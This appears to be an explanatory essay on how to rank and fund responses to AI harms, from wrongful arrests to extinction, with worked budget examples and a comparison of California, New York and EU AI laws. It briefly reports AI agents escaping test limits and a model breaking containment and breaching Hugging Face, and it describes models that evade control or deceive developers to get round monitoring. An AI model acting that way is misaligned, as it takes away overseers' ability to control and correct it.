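Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Bender and Hanna more about misuse than about extinction. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they accept that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that hospitals, schools and power grids will be at real risk from cyberattacks. They also take AI-assisted biological attacks seriously enough to want better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

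Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with people who put catastrophe first is partly factual. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes their claims that AI progress has strict "speed limits" and that people could control advanced AI without first aligning its goals. Events will provide some evidence on both points, but evidence won't settle who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their estimates of the risk. Someone who fears catastrophe can reply that building the technology also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and that its builders should have to justify imposing it.

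Kasirzadeh's disagreement with the catastrophe-first camp is partly about what "existential catastrophe" means. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, defined it as "a single decisive event", not a series of smaller events that together do great harm. A gradual collapse can't meet that definition, however many people it kills. Without the term, the two sides can still disagree about whether a sudden takeover or a slow breakdown is more probable. They would also want different responses. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, for a sudden takeover, and a network of separate bodies watching different sectors for a slow breakdown.

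Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome the second recommendation more than the first. Nuclear controls work, to the extent they do, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable bottleneck for AI. They would also ask what evidence supports the slow scenario, for which Kasirzadeh gives no probability.

Several of these positions are compatible. A person can believe both that extinction forecasts are worthless and that wrongful arrests deserve priority. Brauner and Chan (2023) helped collect signatures for the extinction statement, and the full title of their *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* adds that this "Doesn't Mean We Shouldn't Talk About Present Harms Too".

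### Present harms that aren't mild, and catastrophes that may not be unlikely

The usual contrast is between mild, likely harms and severe, unlikely ones. AI fits this badly on both sides.

A wrongful arrest is a serious harm to the person arrested. News reports have connected chatbots with several suicides, including those of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California. The chatbot's part in such a death may be hard to establish, but the harm is severe. People who call these harms mild usually mean that their total is small compared with a catastrophe, and whether that is true depends on the number of victims.

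Not all experts regard catastrophe as unlikely. Those in the MIT and Queensland survey put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 AI risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a British parliamentary committee took the more traditional view that catastrophic risks are less likely than near-term ones such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though the committee said that nobody could rule them out. These views may conflict less than they seem to, because a purely financial loss could count as catastrophic in the survey. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions", but the survey is weak evidence about disasters on the scale that Coxon and Hubinger have in mind.

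A single hazard, such as loss of control over AI, can also produce both kinds of harm. In a briefing for a debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library reported that experts agreed AI systems couldn't yet undermine human control, though some systems showed rudimentary versions of the necessary abilities. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, an incident that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) raised with the AI minister. According to Axios, a model broke out of its containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The small incidents that have already happened and a takeover that hasn't are on the same risk curve, and the dispute is about how quickly likelihood falls as severity rises.

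### How small harms could add up

Kasirzadeh illustrates the slow route with a scenario set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Household devices give criminals a way into power and communication networks. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. None of these problems threatens humanity's survival by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and governments busy with crises at home fail to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation doesn't recover.

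The mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance spreads along the connections and grows through feedback until it passes a threshold and the whole system changes abruptly. Each harm before that point matters mainly because it leaves the system less able to absorb the next one.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show that a shock can spread quickly, but it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered and the same connections helped distribute vaccines. The scenario therefore makes a stronger case for a large disaster than for an existential one. Kasirzadeh allows for this by offering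 a weaker version of the hypothesis, about catastrophic risk.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh agrees that the interactions are complex and argues that this is why monitoring and computer simulations are needed. This seems a sound research plan, but until someone carries it out, nobody knows how much reducing online fraud, for example, would lower the chance of collapse.

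In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had made the related argument that present uses of AI can make other existential risks worse. They too called for estimates of the relative likelihoods.

Hazards A and B illustrate how such an estimate could affect the comparison. A kills 1,000 people a year, and B causes an expected 10,000 deaths a year. Suppose A also weakens society in a way that accounts for a tenth of B's probability. Eliminating A would then save 1,000 lives directly and another 1,000 in expectation by making B less likely, which doubles the benefit of eliminating A. Eliminating B would still save 10,000 in expectation. Eliminating A would save more lives than eliminating B only if A accounted for more than 90% of B's probability.

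Accumulation therefore makes present harms a higher priority, but not necessarily the highest. How much it does so depends on the harm. Deepfake pornography does terrible damage to its victims but may have little effect on whether a power grid can survive an attack. Someone who tackled present harms only to prevent a collapse might neglect deepfake pornography, which people who put present harms first presumably don't want.

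### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

The charge that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms is partly a claim about psychology. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) says that misinformation and loss of privacy "look inconsequential" beside the end of the world. If so, people who read about extinction should become less worried about everyday harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The participants were 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real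 headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be "if it were to occur". The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

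| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. The only result that favours the distraction hypothesis is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment found no such fall. This is fairly good evidence against a strong effect on individual readers, though the headlines could still slightly reduce how seriously they take the impact of present harms.

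Participants also rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact. They probably thought extinction would be worse than biased decisions or job losses but had no room to show the difference on a scale that stops at 10. The top band of the UK's grid has the same limitation.

A more important limit is that the experiments measured people's ratings, and a person can give high scores to extinction and fraud at once. A government can't spend the same money or parliamentary time on both. A minister who reads about extinction could stay just as worried about fraud and still move staff away from it. Five headlines also can't reproduce years of news coverage and lobbying. Testing whether institutions get distracted would require tracking budgets, research grants and draft laws over time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September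 2026, still treats that question as open. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Even if institutions have neglected present harms, talk of catastrophe may not be the cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge that such talk distracts from present harms into steps. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction creates hype, which attracts investment and so draws attention from present harms. But ChatGPT could have attracted the investment, which could then have caused the fear. Even if the fear brought in money, critics would still have to show that the money made companies or governments neglect present harms.

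### Being worried about a risk and putting it first

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe now recommend talking about it less. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want stronger rules against AI's worst risks, including extinction, but argue that campaigns should emphasize AI's effects on jobs and children instead.

An October 2025 survey tested 18 short messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and picked the message most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and no better than fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, which suggests that people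 may object more to a danger's vagueness than to its scale.

This method gives only relative scores, so a theme can come last and still persuade some people. People who say a message would prompt them to act may also not do so. The result shows which messages people find more moving, but not that jobs are a greater risk than extinction, or even that the public thinks so.

Polls show a similar gap between how many people worry about AI and how highly they rank it among society's problems. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In June 2025, their own organisation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. In that survey, 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, but when people ranked society's problems,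 AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. These answers are consistent, because people can worry about many things but rank only one first. These levels of concern therefore don't prove that the public wants AI at the top of the agenda. The figures also predate the warnings of September 2026, which may have changed both the concern and the ranking.

Trippenbach and colleagues expect attention to present harms to help prevent catastrophes, which is nearly the reverse of the distraction hypothesis. For example, public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, and the same rules could later apply to more dangerous systems. They admit that politicians might instead settle for age limits on chatbots, which would do little to prevent an AI takeover.

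### The UK minister's answer

In February 2026 the government received a parliamentary question about whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, the Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February without saying yes or no (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He said that the government keeps all the register's risks under review, that the 2025 edition mentions AI as a chronic risk, and that the science and technology department has a separate AI risk register that does include loss of control.

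The next edition, published on 14 July 2026, added seven risks. Defence Online (2026) lists five of them: cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems; a "digital resilience failure"; and interference in the democratic process. None of these five is loss of control over AI, although AI could play a part in several.

The register classes AI as a chronic risk and scores only acute ones, so AI as a whole has no likelihood or impact score, and nobody can use the grid to compare a loss of control with a pandemic. The label therefore doesn't mean that officials consider the danger small or improbable. A hospital or local council looking through the register for emergencies to rehearse won't find a loss of control among them, though preparing for a cyberattack on the water supply would address some of the same problems.

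Loss of control over AI could be a chronic problem or a sudden emergency. The House of Lords Library distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people gradually stop supervising systems that are too fast or complex to follow, from active loss of control, in which a system works to escape supervision. The passive kind is chronic, as is the slow accumulation of harms that Kasirzadeh describes. An AI system that escaped and attacked other computers would be an emergency within hours.

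The government has reasons to hesitate. Experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a serious risk, so a score on the grid might suggest knowledge that nobody has. Officials are also working on the problem elsewhere. In a companion answer on 5 March, which Parallel Parliament also records, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan mentioned research at the government's AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment work.

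A danger can be both chronic and acute. The UK government lists changes in terrorism and cyber threats among its chronic risks, and its National Risk Register also has entries for particular terrorist attacks and cyberattacks. The government could treat AI the same way, listing the long-term trend as a chronic risk and a specific loss-of-control incident in the register. Officials would then have to describe a reasonable worst case and estimate its likelihood, and critics could dispute that estimate.

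## Choosing what to do while the ranking is disputed

A budget should depend on how much harm the money would prevent, which can't be read from a ranking of hazards by how much harm they cause. The greatest risk therefore isn't always the best place to spend the next million dollars. A huge volcanic eruption, for example, might be one of the worst things that could happen to a country, but money spent trying to prevent one would be wasted if nobody knows how.

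### What the next payment can prevent

Suppose hazard A kills 1,000 people a year, hazard B kills an average of 10,000 a year, and a government can afford only one of two equally expensive measures. The first would halve A's deaths, saving 500 lives a year. The second would cut B's likelihood by 1%, saving an average of 100 lives a year. The first measure saves more lives for the same money, even though B causes ten times as many deaths on average.

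The measure against B becomes the better choice if it cuts B's likelihood by more than 5%, because 5% of 10,000 is 500. That 5% threshold depends on how likely B is to begin with.

| B's yearly probability | B's expected deaths per year | Cut in B's likelihood that saves 500 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 20,000 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2,000 | 25% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 500 | 100% |

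If the probability of B is 1 in 5,000, B is still the greater risk by expected deaths, but a measure would have to remove a quarter of that risk to prevent as many expected deaths as halving A. If the probability is below 1 in 20,000, even eliminating B would prevent fewer expected deaths than halving A.

The best use of money also changes as a government spends it. Suppose each payment on A halves its remaining toll, and each payment on B cuts its likelihood by about another 1%. Successive payments on A would save 500, 250, 125 and about 63 lives a year, while a payment on B would save about 100. The first three payments should go to A and the fourth to B. Maya, who put B's probability at 1 in 50,000, and Leo, who put it at 1 in 1,000, could agree on the first three even if they still disagreed about which hazard is worse.

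Officials can also check their work on A more easily. Chance changes A's yearly death toll by only about 60, so a fall from 1,000 deaths to 500 would be obvious within a year. Nobody could observe a 1% cut in B's likelihood, so officials would have to infer it from a model. That is a reason to be more sceptical of the estimate of 100 lives saved than of the 500, but not to ignore it, since a government that funded only measures with visible results would never prepare for rare disasters.

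### Why funding in ranked order can fail

Ranking the measures instead of the hazards avoids this mistake but can lead to another. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) compares two common rules for spending a budget. One is to choose the set of measures with the greatest combined benefit, and the other is to score each measure and fund them from the top of the list until the money runs out. Cox argues that these rules conflict when the measures' effects are uncertain and correlated, as when two measures tend to succeed or fail together.

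Suppose hazard B is a pandemic that any of 20 equally likely viruses could start, and a government can afford two of three equally expensive measures.

| Measure | Viruses it stops | Expected lives saved per year on its own |
|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 6,000 |
| Y | 11, all of which X also stops | 5,500 |
| Z | 8, including 6 that X doesn't stop | 4,000 |

Someone working down the list would fund X and Y. Y adds nothing to X, so together they would save 6,000 lives. Funding X and Z would stop 18 of the 20 viruses and save 9,000 lives.

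Recalculating the scores after each purchase solves the problem in this case. Once the government has bought X, Y would save no additional lives and Z would save 3,000, so Z moves up the list. But recalculating can fail when measures depend on each other. A warning siren and a shelter may each be nearly useless alone, so neither would ever reach the top of the list.

Correlation can matter even when measures address different hazards, because two programmes based on the same untested theory might both fail. This makes no difference to someone who cares only about the average number of lives saved, but a cautious person might accept a slightly lower average to avoid the risk of saving nobody. Cox judges sets of measures by expected utility, which can account for this caution.

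According to Cox, scoring systems in counterterrorism, environmental protection, computer security and business generally don't account for these correlations. Cox recommends choosing measures as a portfolio, much as an investor chooses shares. Keisler and Linkov, in *Managing a Portfolio of Risks*, similarly criticise methods that combine risks by simple addition. However, a portfolio calculation needs more information than a ranking, and people who can't agree on B's probability may not agree on how measures against it overlap either. They can still ask, without exact figures, whether a second measure would fail in the same circumstances as the first.

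### Three ways to act without agreement

Suppose Maya and Leo have to spend one budget together. They could spend it all on a measure that halves A's deaths, or all on one that cuts B's likelihood by 10%. They could also split it equally between the two, and each measure would achieve half as much. A fourth option is a joint measure that prevents 350 of A's deaths and cuts B's likelihood by 5%. The table shows how many lives each option saves per year on average.

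| Option | Leo's estimate | Maya's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All on A | 500 | 500 |
| All on B | 1,000 | 20 |
| Half on each | 750 | 260 |
| Joint measure | 850 | 360 |

A joint measure lets them act without either changing their mind. Better ventilation in hospitals, for instance, could reduce deaths from both seasonal and pandemic influenza. But a measure that addresses both harms may reduce each one less than a specialised measure would. In this case, each of them thinks another option would save at least 140 more lives than the joint measure. Some pairs of harms have no useful measure in common, and people seeking money for a project have an incentive to exaggerate how many harms it reduces. Asking for a separate estimate of the project's effect on each hazard makes such claims easier to check.

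Separate budgets let specialists use the methods that suit each hazard, without needing a measure that works on both. They also protect the money for B from being spent on A, which causes a steady stream of deaths. But someone has to decide how large each budget is, which brings back the argument about priorities. Fixed budgets can also outlast the reasons for them. If new evidence showed that B's probability was one in a million, half the money would still go to B until someone changed the split.

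Maya and Leo could instead look for an option that is acceptable on both their estimates. One method is to work out how far each option falls short of the best one on each estimate, then choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Spending everything on A could fall short by up to 500 lives, everything on B by 480, an equal split by 250 and the joint measure by 150. They would therefore choose the joint measure, without having to agree on B's probability. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly advise choosing AI policies that suit a range of risk estimates.

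A serious weakness of this method is that it treats every estimate as equally credible. If good evidence made Maya's figure 90% likely to be right and Leo's 10%, spending everything on A would save 500 lives on average, while the joint measure would save only about 409.

A single extreme estimate can also decide the result. Suppose a colleague puts B's probability at 1 in 100. On that estimate, spending everything on B saves 10,000 lives and the joint measure saves 5,350, a shortfall of 4,650. The largest shortfall from spending everything on B is still 480, which is now lower than for any other option, so it becomes the recommended option even though Maya thinks it would save only 20 people. Comparing percentages of the best result reduces the problem. The joint measure achieves at least 53% on all three estimates, while spending everything on B achieves only 4% on Maya's. Even so, people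 who know how the method works have a reason to exaggerate.

### Separate rules in AI law

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have mostly dealt with AI's catastrophic and everyday harms through separate rules. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act has a category called "systemic risk" for the most capable general-purpose models.

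| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in one incident | Same | "Significant impact", with no figure |
| Likelihood | "Foreseeable and material" | Same | No figure |
| Computing power used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Over 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption |
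| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |

The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts a risk as catastrophic only if the model also does at least one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
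- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model didn't materially contribute to that harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. Neither law counts a fall in the value of shares as property damage.

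Both states place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish their plans for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, follow those plans, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The threshold for reporting an incident is much lower than the one for a catastrophe. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures one person, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Regulators can therefore learn from some near misses in which nobody was hurt.

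These state laws set a much lower threshold for a "catastrophe" than the surveys do. Fifty deaths is one 20,000th of the million deaths in the top category of the MIT and Queensland survey. But the laws' death and dollar thresholds are more consistent with each other than the survey's are. The US Department of Transportation values each death prevented at roughly $13 million, so 50 deaths are equivalent to $650 million, fairly close to the laws' $1 billion threshold.

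Neither state puts a number on likelihood. Two companies could accept the same 1 in 10,000 estimate and disagree about whether the risk is "material". Large developers also choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The laws avoid a public argument over how likely a catastrophe is, but companies still have to judge that likelihood in their own assessments.

#### Harms below the American thresholds

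An incident that seriously injured 40 people and destroyed $500 million of property would fall below both severity thresholds. So would any number of smaller incidents, because the laws count each one separately. Hazard A could kill 1,000 people every year without meeting the definition if AI caused it through separate accidents. Wrongful arrests, unfair loan decisions, suicides linked to chatbots and most scams fall outside the definition for the same reason. A medical system whose errors killed 60 patients at once would pass the threshold for deaths, but probably wouldn't involve any of the three kinds of conduct. The slow accumulation of harms that Kasirzadeh describes would also fall outside the definition, at least until the final cyberattack.

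Other laws cover many of these harms. Most state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Center Forward describes several narrower California measures alongside SB 53, including AB 853, the California AI Transparency Act. The RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue, but it leaves their rights and remedies under other laws intact. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but an injured person would have to rely on older law, such as negligence, fraud or discrimination law.

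The state rules are still changing. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law requiring AI developers to have outsiders audit their safety practices. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, describes it as the third in an apparently coordinated set with the California and New York laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

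Federal policy has moved in the other direction. A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). In June 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

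#### The EU's categories

The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and has stricter rules for greater risks. *Risk levels*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that most applications, such as spam filters, face few rules or none. Systemic risk has a narrower definition. According to the European Commission, such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, be able to spread widely, and have a significant impact on the EU market through the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society.

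The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. AI Act Documents' *Article 55* lists four extra duties for the companies that provide these models:

1. Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks.
3. Track and report serious incidents.
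4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, they estimate the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk and keep adding safeguards until the risk is acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

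There is no minimum number of deaths for a harm to count as systemic, so whether it does depends largely on which models can cause it. Simple software that unfairly rejects job applicants could harm many people without posing a systemic risk, because the problem isn't specific to the most advanced models. The AI Act has separate "high-risk" rules for uses such as hiring, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Until then, rejected applicants must rely mainly on existing discrimination and data protection law.

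The duties for systemic risk therefore started more than two years before those for hiring software, but this doesn't show that the EU ranks catastrophe first. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the problems that led to the changes partly to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It also bans AI systems meant to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. These bans, which the Slovenian regulator AKOS says start on 2 December 2026, have no minimum number of victims.

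### Signs that the comparison has gone wrong

Several warning signs are visible without any expert knowledge of the hazards:

- **The ranking has no time horizon.** Hazard A usually kills more people than B over 50 years, but fewer over 10,000.
- **One hazard's worst case is set against another's average.** Comparing B's 10 million deaths with A's yearly 1,000 makes B look 10,000 times as bad, when its expected toll is only ten times as high. The opposite mistake is to compare A with a typical year of B, in which nobody dies.
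- **Only one estimate assumes new safeguards.** In the MIT and Queensland survey, assuming cost-effective safeguards cut the estimated chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by almost half. Comparing estimates for two hazards is misleading unless both make similar assumptions.
- **A yearly total is set against a single event.** Scams that cost $20 billion a year and a cyberattack that costs $20 billion once are equal for one year only.
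- **No new evidence could change the priority.** Maya would put B first if she learned that its probability was above 1 in 10,000. Someone who can't name any such finding may be relying on a value, such as fairness or concern for future generations, and should say which one. It is a worse sign when every event supports the same conclusion, as when a person treats each near miss as proof of danger and each quiet year as luck, or each near miss as proof that the safeguards work and each quiet year as proof that nobody needed them.
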